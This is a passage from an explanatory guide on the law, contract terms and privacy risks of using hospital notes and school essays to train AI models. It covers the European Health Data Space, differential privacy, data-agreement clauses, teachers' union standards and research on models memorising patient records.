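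American companies will face a further hurdle. Cervera de la Cruz, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *Driving AI Health Innovation through the European Health Data Space*, think it unlikely that the Commission will soon recognise the United States as offering EU researchers equivalent access. They suggest that American companies work with an EU institution or set up an EU subsidiary, which could apply for permits itself. The GDPR's transfer rules would still apply to any personal data the subsidiary sent to the United States.

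### Whether the trained model may leave

The Regulation lets companies train AI in these environments but download only non-personal data. It does not specify whether a trained model counts as personal data. If the weights contain memorised parts of Alder's notes, downloading the model could mean downloading personal data, which is one of the offences with the highest fines. If the chance of identifying anyone through the model is insignificant, the company may download it.

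In *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation*, Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026) expect the developer to reduce the risk that a model reveals personal data, and the access body to make the final decision. They ask for an assessment of both the model's weights and its output, because a model that drafts letters, for example, might reproduce a real patient's history. Where a large model is hard to assess directly, they advise the developer to train on anonymised data or use a method such as differential privacy.

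The first option is little use for Alder's notes because free text is so hard to anonymize. Differential privacy is applied during training. The developer calculates how each example would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together, and mixes in random noise before adjusting the weights. No single example can then have much influence on the model.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ only in one person's data, M the training process, and S any set of models that the process might produce. Training is differentially private if

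P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every such D, D′ and S. The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε measures the possible loss of privacy. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, including Maria's notes makes any particular outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 8, the limit is about 2,980 times, which promises very little.

The developer also has to decide whether to limit the influence of each note or of each patient. If it caps each note's influence at an ε of 1, and Maria has seven notes, the guarantee for her weakens to an ε of 7, or a factor of about 1,100. Alder should therefore ask for a guarantee per patient.

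The noise added for differential privacy makes the model less accurate, and it tends to hide rare cases first. Brinkmann and colleagues recommend training a second model without noise inside the environment, so that the developer can measure the lost accuracy before exporting anything. A model that stays inside the environment and produces only aggregated results does not need differential privacy.

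Lehväslaiho and colleagues doubt that access bodies can check every export. They consider some exports easy to review and others, such as a complex mix of data types, "outright impossible". An access body would need experts in every field of health research. They propose training researchers, giving them automated tools, and keeping a copy of every export for later investigation. This approach works reasonably well for a table in a journal article but badly for a model, because many hospitals may have installed the model before anyone discovers a leak.

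British research environments have faced the same question for longer. *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from a UK research project, gives advice that starts before a project begins. HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, which sets the rules for an environment in Dundee, judges a model by its type and training settings, and asks researchers for well-documented code. The type matters because some models contain their training data. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, stores patient records and classifies a new patient by comparing them with those records. A risk score with ten coefficients, calculated from thousands of patients, reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

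Under the Regulation's current wording, a simple risk score should usually be able to leave the controlled environment. A language model fine-tuned on Alder's notes probably should not, unless the developer used differential privacy with a low ε or can produce other strong evidence. The company could keep the model inside and let hospitals send it questions, but each workspace serves one project for a limited time, and someone would have to check the answers too. NIH's rule on genomic data avoids this problem by restricting every generative model trained on the data.

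The Commission's technical requirements, due by March 2027, could clarify the legal position. A company taking its model to California may also need to meet extra conditions, because under Article 88 even non-personal health data can count as "highly sensitive" if sending them abroad creates a risk of re-identification.

### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Foresight, an English research project, kept its trained model inside the controlled environment but still faced problems over the purpose for which the NHS had collected the data. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built the model to predict a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as Epic's Comet does.

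According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people from November 2018 to December 2023. It included more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, such as hospital admissions and vaccinations. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had removed identifying details from the data, and only approved researchers could enter its controlled environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing but had no access to the data or the model.

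The researchers had good reason to want so many records. Chris Tomlinson, who co-led the project, argued in King's College London's announcement that a model must be trained on data from patients with every condition to benefit them all, and that research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases.

The dispute over legality was about whether Foresight served a Covid-19 purpose. In 2020 the health secretary directed the NHS to collect data from GPs (family doctors) to deal with the pandemic. NHS England presented Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, which would keep it within that purpose. This argument is plausible for a model of patients' health after infection, but weaker for one trained on 40,000 types of event. NHS England's page also listed uses beyond Covid-19 among the team's next aims.

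Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that NHS England was using the GP data to train an AI model. In a statement on 4 June 2025 (RCGP, 2025), the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that GPs are responsible for their patients' data and wanted to be sure that nobody was using it beyond its scope. The committee asked NHS England to pause the processing and refer itself to the ICO, and NHS England paused the project.

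In July the campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that NHS England could not produce records showing how it had decided that the use was lawful. The group had found one line in a 2020 register of data uses, three years before the project began. In September the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. NHS England's page, last edited on 14 July 2025, still listed the project as paused. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential also disputed the results, asserting that the project's own preprint shows no evidence of success.

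The environment protected the records from outsiders, but whether the NHS was allowed to use them for this purpose was a separate question. None of the critics' main objections concerned a leak. The EHDS would have addressed some of their complaints, though it would not have given GPs a veto. It expressly permits AI training and requires access bodies to publish every permit, with reasons, within 30 working days.

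### Student records

The EU has no equivalent system for school records, but researchers have built smaller ones. The MOOC Replication Framework, developed at the University of Michigan and the University of Pennsylvania, holds data from the universities' online courses. An outside researcher submits packaged code for an experiment. The system trains and tests the model on the students' data and returns measures of the model's performance, without ever showing the researcher a student's record.

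FERPA counts access to identifiable records as a disclosure, so a developer whose staff read students' work in a controlled workspace needs consent or an exception, even if they take nothing away. If the developer instead sends in code and receives only overall scores, the university has a good argument that it has disclosed nothing. This is less convenient, because researchers have to correct their code without looking at the records that caused an error.

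Birch could run the marking company's code on its essays in the same way, and give the company a few invented essays for testing. The company would learn how closely its program agreed with Birch's teachers, which would help it decide whether the essays were worth pursuing. Taking the trained program away would again raise the question of what the weights contain. Birch could reduce the privacy risk by training only on the 90,000 essays on set topics, after removing identifying details. Pupils' copyright would still be an issue, because training copies the essays even on Birch's own computers.

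## Writing the data agreement

Once the law permits sharing, a contract sets most of what the recipient may do. Contracts matter most for de-identified data. If Alder sold its de-identified notes without conditions, HIPAA would not stop the buyer from reselling them or trying to work out which patients they describe. FERPA would not stop a buyer of Birch's de-identified essays from doing the same. A contract can forbid both and can also settle matters that privacy law barely covers, such as who owns the trained model.

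A contract cannot make an unlawful disclosure lawful, and it binds only the parties. Birch cannot license copyright its pupils own, and someone who buys a leaked copy of Alder's notes is not bound by Alder's contract. Patients usually cannot enforce the contract unless it expressly gives them that right. Even a successful lawsuit cannot make a published diagnosis private again.

### Four kinds of contract

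| Contract | When the parties use it | What it must cover | May the developer train its own product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associate agreement | A contractor handles PHI for a US hospital | Permitted uses, safeguards, breach reports, the same limits for subcontractors, and return or destruction at the end if feasible | Doubtful, because HIPAA generally limits the contractor to the hospital's own purposes |
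| Data use agreement | A recipient gets a limited data set or de-identified records | For a limited data set, the promises HIPAA lists; for de-identified records, whatever the parties agree | Yes, if the agreement allows it and, for a limited data set, the purpose qualifies |
| Processor contract | A supplier handles personal data for a controller in the EU or UK | Written instructions, confidentiality, security, approval of subcontractors, help with people's requests, audits, and deletion or return | No, because it would become a controller |
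| School data-privacy agreement | A supplier handles pupils' records for a US school | The school's direct control under FERPA, and any terms state law adds | Depends on the clause about de-identified data |

Alder would sell its de-identified notes under a data use agreement. No federal law prescribes the terms, so Alder has more freedom to negotiate them than in its other contracts, but it also risks more if it signs the company's standard form.

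Many American school districts start from a shared model agreement. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches* reports that the Student Data Privacy Consortium released it in 2020, after schools and suppliers had struggled to write agreements that suited both. A supplier that signs the offer attached to the agreement gives other districts the same terms. Access 4 Learning Community's *National Research Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2025) is a separate version for researchers. A Utah district signed it with a research group at Columbia University's Teachers College.

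### Clauses on using the data

The wordings below are invented and assume that Alder's notes go to the company for its discharge-letter model.

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Company may use the notes for its business purposes and as the law permits." | "Company may use the notes only to fine-tune and test its discharge-letter model." |
| Derived data | "Company may de-identify or aggregate the notes and use the results freely." | "Anything Company makes from the notes remains subject to this agreement, even if it identifies nobody." |
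| Service improvement | "Company may use the notes to improve its services." | "Company may use the notes to correct faults in the discharge-letter model. It may not train or test any other model on them." |
| Re-identification | "Company will not knowingly re-identify patients." | "Company will not try to identify or contact anyone in the notes. It will report accidental identification within two days and bind every later recipient to this clause in writing." |
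| Combining data | "Company may enrich the notes with data from other sources." | "Company may mix the notes with other training text but may not link them to any other record about a person." |

A purpose clause that refers to the law or to another document can allow more uses than it lists. OpenAI's student data agreement (2025) limits the company to using student data to provide its service "or as otherwise permitted or required by Privacy Laws". It also allows any use that OpenAI's main services agreement permits, so a school has to read both. OpenAI's general policy is not to train on education customers' content by default. A school that relies on this policy should write it into the contract.

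The purposes an agreement covers can also expand after signing. Williams's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, version 2.2 of the shared text, lets a supplier add products related to the original ones, and the kinds of data they need, by notifying the district. The additions take effect unless the district objects in writing within 30 days. Birch should decide who reads these notices, since a new product might be an AI tool that collects much more of pupils' writing.

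#### Derived data

The definition of "student data" often matters more than the clauses that protect that data. OpenAI's agreement excludes de-identified data from the definition. OpenAI may share this data, use it for any purpose privacy law allows, and keep it after the contract ends.

Version 2.2 of the shared text is stricter but still gives suppliers considerable freedom. A supplier may use de-identified data to develop and improve its educational products, even after the district has left or asked for deletion. It may not pass the data to a third party without the district's permission. Under these terms, Birch's essay supplier could argue that it may train its own marking tool on de-identified essays, but it could not sell them to the AI company.

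Districts can change such terms, but they must use a different version of the form. In Wilson Language Training's *Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2026), a Colorado district amended the model agreement to bar its supplier from training AI on student data.

Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026) also excludes de-identified data from "Student Data", although the company promises not to re-identify them. Anthropic's school terms protect much of what this exclusion leaves out by barring training on anything users type in or the model answers. The ban applies whether or not the text identifies anyone, so it is more useful to a school than a promise about personal information alone.

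Hospitals face the same problem. Morgan Lewis warns that many business associate agreements now let AI vendors de-identify records and combine them with other clients' data. If Alder's existing vendor has that permission, even carefully negotiated terms for the sale to the AI company would not cover the data that leaves the hospital through the vendor.

#### Service improvement

HIPAA and California's AB 1159 leave room for argument over whether improving a product includes training a model on customers' records. A contract can avoid this dispute by defining improvement and addressing training separately. It should define training to include testing and fine-tuning, or a developer could claim that running two versions of its model on the records to choose between them was not training.

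#### Re-identification

Some states forbid re-identification where HIPAA does not. Texas bars anyone from re-identifying a patient without consent. California requires contracts for de-identified patient data to state that the file contains such data and to ban re-identification.

Under general consumer privacy laws, such as Virginia's, companies that hold de-identified data must publicly promise not to re-identify the data and must bind recipients by contract. These laws mostly exempt health records de-identified under HIPAA, so Alder shouldn't assume they protect its notes.

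The duty to bind later recipients, which lawyers call a flow-down, has to reach every company that handles the file. If the AI company stores Alder's notes with a cloud provider, hires a labelling firm and is later bought by a competitor, all three of those other companies need to be under the same ban. The shared school text requires equivalent terms for subcontractors, but its ban on selling student data does not apply when the supplier itself is sold.

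The ban should also allow legitimate checks. If the company searches the notes for leftover names so it can report them, it is helping Alder, and penalizing this would discourage the search.

#### Combining data

Records that are harmless on their own can identify someone once a company links them. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) gives the example of a pupil whose essay describes a family fight on holiday in Maine and shows signs of dyslexia. One teacher uploads material about reading help for dyslexic pupils, and another uploads a request for a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. Together, the three documents could reveal the pupil's identity, disability and family situation.

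A complete ban on mixing data would be impractical, because developers often train on several sources at once, as NYU Langone did with Lang1. Alder can allow this and still forbid the company to match Alder's notes with insurance claims, voter lists or another hospital's records. Anthropic's school agreement forbids combining customers' personal data with data from elsewhere, except as privacy law permits. That exception is so broad that the school has to find out what the law permits.

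### Checking, security and deletion

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | "Company will answer reasonable questions about its practices." | "Company will log every training run that uses the notes. Once a year, and after any breach, Alder's auditor may inspect the logs." |
| Security | "Company will use industry-standard security." | "Company will keep the notes encrypted on one named system, limit access to named staff, log each access, and report a suspected breach within 48 hours." |
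| Deletion | "Company will delete the notes when it no longer needs them." | "Within 30 days after this agreement ends, Company will delete the notes, all backups and every dataset made from them, and a senior officer will confirm this in writing." |

A SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls, can show that staff needed two-factor login, but it does not normally show which datasets went into a model. Anthropic's school agreement provides such reports and lets a customer run an audit at its own expense, usually no more than once a year and with details both sides accept. Few districts could afford that, so Birch might do better to hire one auditor jointly with other districts.

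Alder can also add a few invented patients to the file. If one later appears in another company's dataset, Alder will know that someone passed the notes on. Alder should keep the list of invented patients secret, and keep it very short so that they don't distort the model.

Anthropic promises notice of a breach within 48 hours, while OpenAI promises it "without undue delay". OpenAI may revise its security measures. If a revision materially weakens them, the customer has five business days to end the agreement, which is very little time for a school board that meets once a month.

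The remedies clause needs care because Alder may be unable to prove in court that misuse of de-identified notes caused it any loss. The parties can agree in advance on a sum to be paid for misuse, although a US court may refuse to enforce one far above any reasonable estimate of the harm. Alder should also be able to seek an immediate court order, end the agreement, and recover its costs if patients sue over something the company did. Law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Hospitals Are Fueling AI Innovation, Should They Own A Piece Of It* (2026) recommends detailed clauses on recovering such costs, along with promises about data security.

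A deletion clause should list what the company must delete. Training usually produces cleaned copies, labelled extracts and saved versions of the model, and a clause that names only "the notes" may cover none of these. Anthropic's school agreement requires deletion within 30 days after the contract ends, with exceptions for purposes such as meeting legal duties and preventing harmful use. The shared school text allows 60 days and exempts de-identified data. It is harder to know whether deletion can remove what a model has already learned, so the contract should at least require a list of every model trained on the notes.

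### Ownership and payment

The agreement should state who owns the notes, the datasets made from them, and the trained model. Sheppard Mullin advises hospitals to settle ownership of the data and of derived datasets at the start. Limits on what the company may do with the notes protect Alder better than a declaration that Alder owns the data, which does little because US law recognises no general property right in medical facts.

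A weak clause on the model would read, "Company owns all improvements and derivative works." A stronger one would read, "Company owns its starting model. It may license the version trained on the notes only to hospitals, and Alder may use that version without charge while the agreement lasts." Alder could ask to own the fine-tuned weights, as the Mayo Clinic did in its partnership with Microsoft. But a hospital whose dataset is one among many has less bargaining power than the Mayo Clinic, and owning the weights would make Alder responsible for deciding who may have them.

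Suppose the company offers 50 cents a note, or $680,000 for 1.36 million notes, and Alder proposes $200,000 plus 3% of the product's sales. Alder's proposal pays more only if sales exceed $16 million, because 3% of that is $480,000, the difference between the two upfront payments. A strong royalty clause would give the percentage, define which products count, and let Alder's accountant inspect the company's books, instead of promising only "a fair share of revenue".

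Royalties also give the hospital a reason to favour wider sales, even those it might otherwise question on privacy grounds, so someone with no stake in the income should approve later changes. Sheppard Mullin adds that joint ventures with for-profit AI companies can endanger a hospital's tax exemption. All of this assumes that the notes are properly de-identified. Otherwise, HIPAA's ban on selling PHI would apply to the fee, the royalty and the free licence.

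### The teachers' union standard

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union, has negotiated a much stricter ban on training than most of these school contracts contain. Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) in September. The AFT runs the academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The training ban also covers benchmarking a model on pupils' or teachers' data. It applies to prompts, uploaded files and metadata, including data the supplier collected before signing, and it continues indefinitely after the agreement ends. Suppliers also may not use the data to generate synthetic data, which would otherwise be an obvious way around the ban.

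The one exception allows processing that is reasonably necessary to protect users or the product, such as detecting self-harm, grooming, threats or hacking. A supplier may use the data to improve a particular safety tool but not a general model. It must process as little data as possible and prove that each use qualifies. On request, a senior officer must confirm in writing each year that nothing learned from the data has moved from safety systems into other products. Because a safety function may be part of a larger model, an auditor would need technical records to check that the supplier had kept the two apart.

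Suppliers must hold independent certificates for security, privacy and AI management, or be working towards them. Microsoft does not yet have the AI management certificate, ISO 42001, and aims to get it by the end of 2027, about eight months before its two-year commitment expires.

In November, Anthropic signed an agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction that has the same definitions and training ban as Microsoft's earlier one. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026) reports, based on information from the union, that the terms apply automatically to existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, Anthropic's product for educators.

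#### Doubts about its reach

Accounts differ on whether a district has to act to get the protections. Under the written standard, districts can enforce the protections once their contracts include them. But *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said they would take effect for every district on 1 November, whether or not it took any action. K-12 Dive reported that districts could add the terms to current Microsoft contracts without renegotiating. A district should do so, because a signed amendment will be easier to enforce than a statement at a press conference.

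The standard's exclusion of general-purpose products leaves a larger gap. If a pupil types an essay in an ordinary word processor, the ban on AI training may not apply, and the school then has only the protections in the rest of its contract.

The standard also treats de-identified technical data, which it calls telemetry, separately. A supplier may use telemetry for "product improvements" but not to train generative models or profile pupils. This rule is reasonable for crash reports and loading times, but less clear for records of pupils' clicks on hints, which could help a non-generative program predict their marks.

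Microsoft or Anthropic could presumably leave with the 60 days' notice the standard allows, but the ban on training with data already collected would continue. If a supplier breaks the terms, the academy must normally consult senior staff and give the supplier time to fix the breach before removing it. The academy and the districts can still ask a court for an immediate order against prohibited training.

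In its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomes the training ban but objects that schools will have to enforce it. It argues that regulators should do so instead, and that pupils who use the same companies' products at home will probably have no such protection. The objection about enforcement is hard to answer for a district with no privacy staff. The group's director, Josh Golin, also worries that schools will take good privacy terms as proof that the tools belong in classrooms.

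Coverage also remains limited. ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still discussing terms in September and that Google, the dominant supplier of school technology in the United States, had not said whether it would offer similar protections.

A ban on training does not give anyone permission to share records. According to Sparks, Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who upload pupils' work without their district's approval might still breach FERPA.

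### The terms of Epic's Cosmos

Hospitals that want better models can pool their records instead of selling them to a developer. Health systems that use Epic's software can choose to contribute to Cosmos, Epic's pool of patient records, and receive access in return. Epic removes names and other direct identifiers and matches records of the same patient from different hospitals. Approved users study the pooled data on Epic's systems and can take away results but not copies of patients' records. The pool's rules forbid attempts to identify patients.

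Epic trained its Comet models on the records of 118 million patients, with an average of about 970 events each. A history that detailed is probably unique even without a name, so the agreement's rules on access and re-identification matter as much as removing identifiers.

Alder's 200,000 patients would make up less than 0.2% of such a dataset, but the hospital could use models trained on all of it. Only hospitals that contribute records may use the tools, which is fairer than a sale in which one hospital supplies notes and a company sells the result to others.

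But Alder would have much less control than under its own contract. It would be one of more than 300 systems represented by an elected council, and it could not write its own purpose clause. The same company, Epic, supplies the hospitals' software, runs the pool and develops the models. Before joining, Alder should ask whether the rules can change without its consent, whether Epic may ever license the models to outsiders, and what happens to its records if it leaves.

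### Documents for the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to document their training data, but often only the data holder has reliable information about it. A developer that plans to sell in Europe will therefore ask for that information in the contract, even from an American hospital or school.

The duties differ by type of system. Programs that evaluate pupils' learning count as "high-risk", so Birch's marking program would qualify. AI in a medical device also qualifies if the device needs an independent safety assessment, but a tool that only drafts discharge letters may not. Developers of high-risk systems must record where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, how they selected, labelled and cleaned the data, and what gaps or biases could affect the system. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties to December 2027 for uses such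 as marking and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had to keep technical documentation on the type and origin of their training data, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained on. For models already on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't have these duties. The European Commission's guidelines treat it as a new provider only if it changes the model substantially, which generally means using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

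Alder and Birch could attach a short data sheet to their contracts:

| Fact | Alder's notes | Birch's essays |
|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Treating patients | Teaching and assessing pupils |
| Size | 1.36 million notes | 90,000 essays on set topics |
| Labels | Diagnoses entered by the hospital | Marks and comments from Birch's teachers |
| Cleaning | Names replaced and dates shifted, with the error rate found in tests | Names replaced and school names deleted, with the error rate found in tests |
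| Known gaps | No addiction unit, student clinic or genetics clinic | No personal stories |

The gaps affect how the models perform. A model trained without notes from the addiction unit may draft poor letters for that unit's patients, and a program trained only on essays about novels may misjudge a pupil's account of a family event. A developer could not discover the gaps from the files alone, since Alder and Birch left these records out for legal reasons.

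The sheet should report accurate error rates, and the contract should not contradict them. Developers often ask the data holder to guarantee that a file contains no identifying details. At a 99% detection rate, about 130,000 of Alder's notes would still contain at least one, so the guarantee would be false when Alder signed it. Alder can instead promise that it used the method its expert approved, and require the company to report and delete any identifier it finds.

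## What the trained model keeps and what can be withdrawn

A deletion clause can require the AI company to erase Alder's notes, but the company will still have a model whose weights those notes changed. Most of what the model learned will be general, such as the usual layout of a discharge letter. If it also memorised passages about particular patients, the company will still have some of their information after erasing the files.

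Researchers measure memorisation mainly in two ways. In extraction, they prompt the model and check whether it reproduces text from its training data. In membership inference, they try to work out whether the model was trained on a particular record. The usual clue is that a model predicts its training examples slightly more confidently than similar examples it was not trained on.

Membership in a training set can be sensitive in itself. Someone who learns that a general hospital's training set includes Maria Keller learns little more than that she was a patient there. If the set came from an HIV clinic, they probably learn her diagnosis.

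### Extracting patients' notes

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, researchers further trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on 378,035 family practice notes, leaving the names in. They then prompted it with what different people might know about a patient and looked for 30-token runs that matched that patient's notes.

Public facts such as age, occupation and marital status drew out very little. Only 4.8% of the generated text matched, and the outputs revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. The details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice) drew out far more. With them, 95.9% of outputs contained copied passages, on average from nearly three different notes. The outputs scored 91% at revealing abortions and 82% at revealing HIV, where 50% is guessing.

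The team ran the same prompts for similar patients whose notes it had left out of training. When the prompts included appointment details, the average score was 22 points higher for patients in the training data, so the model was not just guessing well from age and sex. When the prompts included only public facts, the two groups' average scores did not differ.

The experiment is close to a worst case. The team chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of normal findings. If Alder replaces names and shifts dates, a real appointment reminder will no longer match the notes, but leftover identifiers and unusual illnesses would remain.

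In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 identifiable inpatient records from Yale to suggest diagnoses. It reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 places. A related medical model repeated a 30-token passage more often when prompts were longer, in 4.6% of responses to 50-token prompts and 30.5% of responses to 500-token prompts. Before fine-tuning, its rate on the longer prompts was already 8.8%, so some of the matches were stock phrases.

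Stopping training early reduces memorisation but doesn't prevent it. In the Yale experiment, copying rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. The risk also varies by type of identifier. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which used German hospital records, found that fine-tuning could make dates and postal codes harder to extract, but names remained a risk.

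Models trained on coded events seem to leak less. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested one trained on a public hospital dataset. Given only a patient's age, the model never confidently predicted a sensitive diagnosis. Given the first 50 codes in a patient's record, it predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients and was correct for about 72% of them. Because some of those predictions were ordinary medical inference, the team changed details such as the patient's age and checked whether the prediction changed, which can be a sign of memorisation.

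Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that an attack requiring a dozen known laboratory results poses very little risk, because anyone who has those results already has access to the record. This is a good argument about coded data but a weaker one about notes, where an attack needed only an appointment reminder.

Image generators can reproduce patients' scans without being given any information about the patients. In *RELICT-NI*, reviewers judged 90% of one generator's head CT scans to be replicas of training scans, compared with 10% of another generator's blood-vessel images.

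### Detecting who was in the training data

Average results for membership inference are often reassuring. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that answers questions about patients' records, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. The attack scored 54%, barely above guessing. With false alarms on 1% of the other pairs, the attack caught only 1.46% of the training pairs. At that setting, if half the candidates were in the training data, about 59% of the pairs it flagged would be training pairs.

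The result depends heavily on how the developer builds the model. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is not Exposure*, trained small classifiers on top of existing image models to read chest X-rays. For each combination, they trained 200 versions on random halves of the patients, then compared each patient's scores from versions trained with and without that patient's scans.

| Image model and classifier | Diagnostic score | Attack score | Patients whom the attack could detect with a score of 90% or more |
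|---|---|---|---|
| General biomedical model, simple classifier | 73.3% | 56.8% | 0.0% |
| Radiology model, simple classifier | 77.2% | 69.4% | 1.4% |
| Radiology model, larger classifier | 76.6% | 90.7% | 59.6% |

The larger classifier exposed far more patients and was no better at diagnosis. Removing information about age, sex and race from the image data did not change the leakage, so a hospital can't use that step to protect privacy.

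Averages can also hide a few badly exposed patients. A 2026 audit in *Nature* measured each patient's risk separately for medical AI models across seven large datasets. Hellmich (2026) reports that the attacks failed for much of the data but linked some patients to a model with almost complete certainty. Larger models were more vulnerable, according to MCML (2026), a Munich research centre. These audits assume a strong attacker who has the patient's record and can train many comparison models on similar data. Few outsiders could do that, but a company with its own medical data might.

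Memorisation can harm patients even if nobody attacks the model. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained models on patients' older records and tested them on the same patients' later ones. When a patient returned with a new condition, models trained on that patient's earlier records were more likely to miss it. Some effects appeared in heart tracings recorded more than 25 years later. De-identification makes this hard to prevent, because the hospital can't easily tell which returning patients were in the training data.

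The type of model also made a large difference. On emergency department records, including a patient in training significantly changed the predictions for 93.5% of that patient's training records with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.8% with logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. Alder could compare both for its sepsis model and choose logistic regression if it is accurate enough.

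All these experiments used health records, so their leakage rates don't transfer to Birch's essays, but the conditions that increased leakage could also apply there. A classmate may know an essay's question and opening sentence, which would make a useful prompt for extracting the rest. Birch could ask the marking company to add a few invented essays to the training set and then try to extract them from the finished program.

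### Whether the weights are personal data

If a model's weights are personal data, the GDPR covers storing, sharing and using the model, and patients can ask for erasure. European regulators have disagreed about whether weights are personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and records only statistical relations between them, and because extracting personal data usually takes disproportionate effort. On this view, people have rights over the system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. Training must still comply with the GDPR, but a breach during training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

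The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires regulators to assess case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training set. Regulators should look at the choice of data, the training method, the results of attacks on the model and who can access it. A model that only a hospital's staff can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download.

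The experiments support the EDPB's approach over Hamburg's. Hamburg's description may fit many models, but it is hard to apply to one that responds to an appointment reminder by printing passages from three of a patient's notes. Because the risk must be insignificant for every person, an average attack score of 54% can't prove that a model is anonymous, and a developer would have to test the most exposed patients.

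Some models are not anonymous because they are designed to reproduce personal data. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice. A program that imitates named pupils' writing would be in much the same position.

Later rulings have not settled the question for data protection. The *SRB* judgment of September 2025 suggests that the same model could be personal data for a developer that can extract notes from it and anonymous for a clinic that can only receive its letters. In two copyright cases in November 2025, courts considered what a model's weights contain. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models had stored song lyrics, because simple prompts reproduced them. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them. Both were first-instance decisions that depended on evidence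 about the particular model, as the EDPB's test does.

### Whether weights trained on PHI are PHI

HIPAA's definition of PHI covers identifiable health information "in any form or medium". If a prompt can make the model output Maria's name and diagnosis, there is a strong argument that the weights are a medium that holds PHI. A simple risk score contains no identifiable information, even if Alder used PHI to calculate it.

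There is little US authority on when a trained model contains protected health information (PHI). HHS's January 2025 proposal treats PHI inside models as protected, but it gives no test for deciding when a model contains any, and it isn't binding. For de-identified data, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) write in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that evidence of a model reproducing patients' information could undermine a hospital's claim under Safe Harbor that it knows of no way to identify those patients. They consider it legally uncertain how that condition applies to leaking models.

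If the weights are PHI, sending the model to another hospital is a disclosure, licensing it may be a sale of PHI, and its theft may be a reportable breach. Alder should treat a model trained on identifiable notes as PHI until an expert has tested it. For the company's model, the expert who approves the de-identified notes could also set the extraction tests that the model must pass before release.

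### When a patient, parent or hospital wants the data back

Under HIPAA, a patient can revoke an authorisation in writing, but not for what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. Researchers may keep using data they already hold as far as the integrity of the study requires. If Alder sold de-identified notes without authorisation, the patient has nothing to revoke under HIPAA. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful, but a developer with no other legal basis must stop processing the data and generally erase it. Erasure isn't required if it would seriously impair research.

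FERPA lets parents ask a school to correct inaccurate records but gives them no general right to have records deleted. COPPA, however, lets parents make a commercial website delete information it collected from a child under 13.

When a contract ends, a business associate may say that it cannot feasibly return or destroy PHI held in a model's weights. It could then keep the model as long as it keeps protecting the PHI and limits its use, so the contract should settle this in advance.

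Removing someone's records from the source files keeps them out of the next model, but Alder has to know which records to remove. Destroying the list that links Maria to patient K-2093 would make it harder for anyone to identify her, but also harder for Alder to honour her withdrawal.

### Retraining and unlearning

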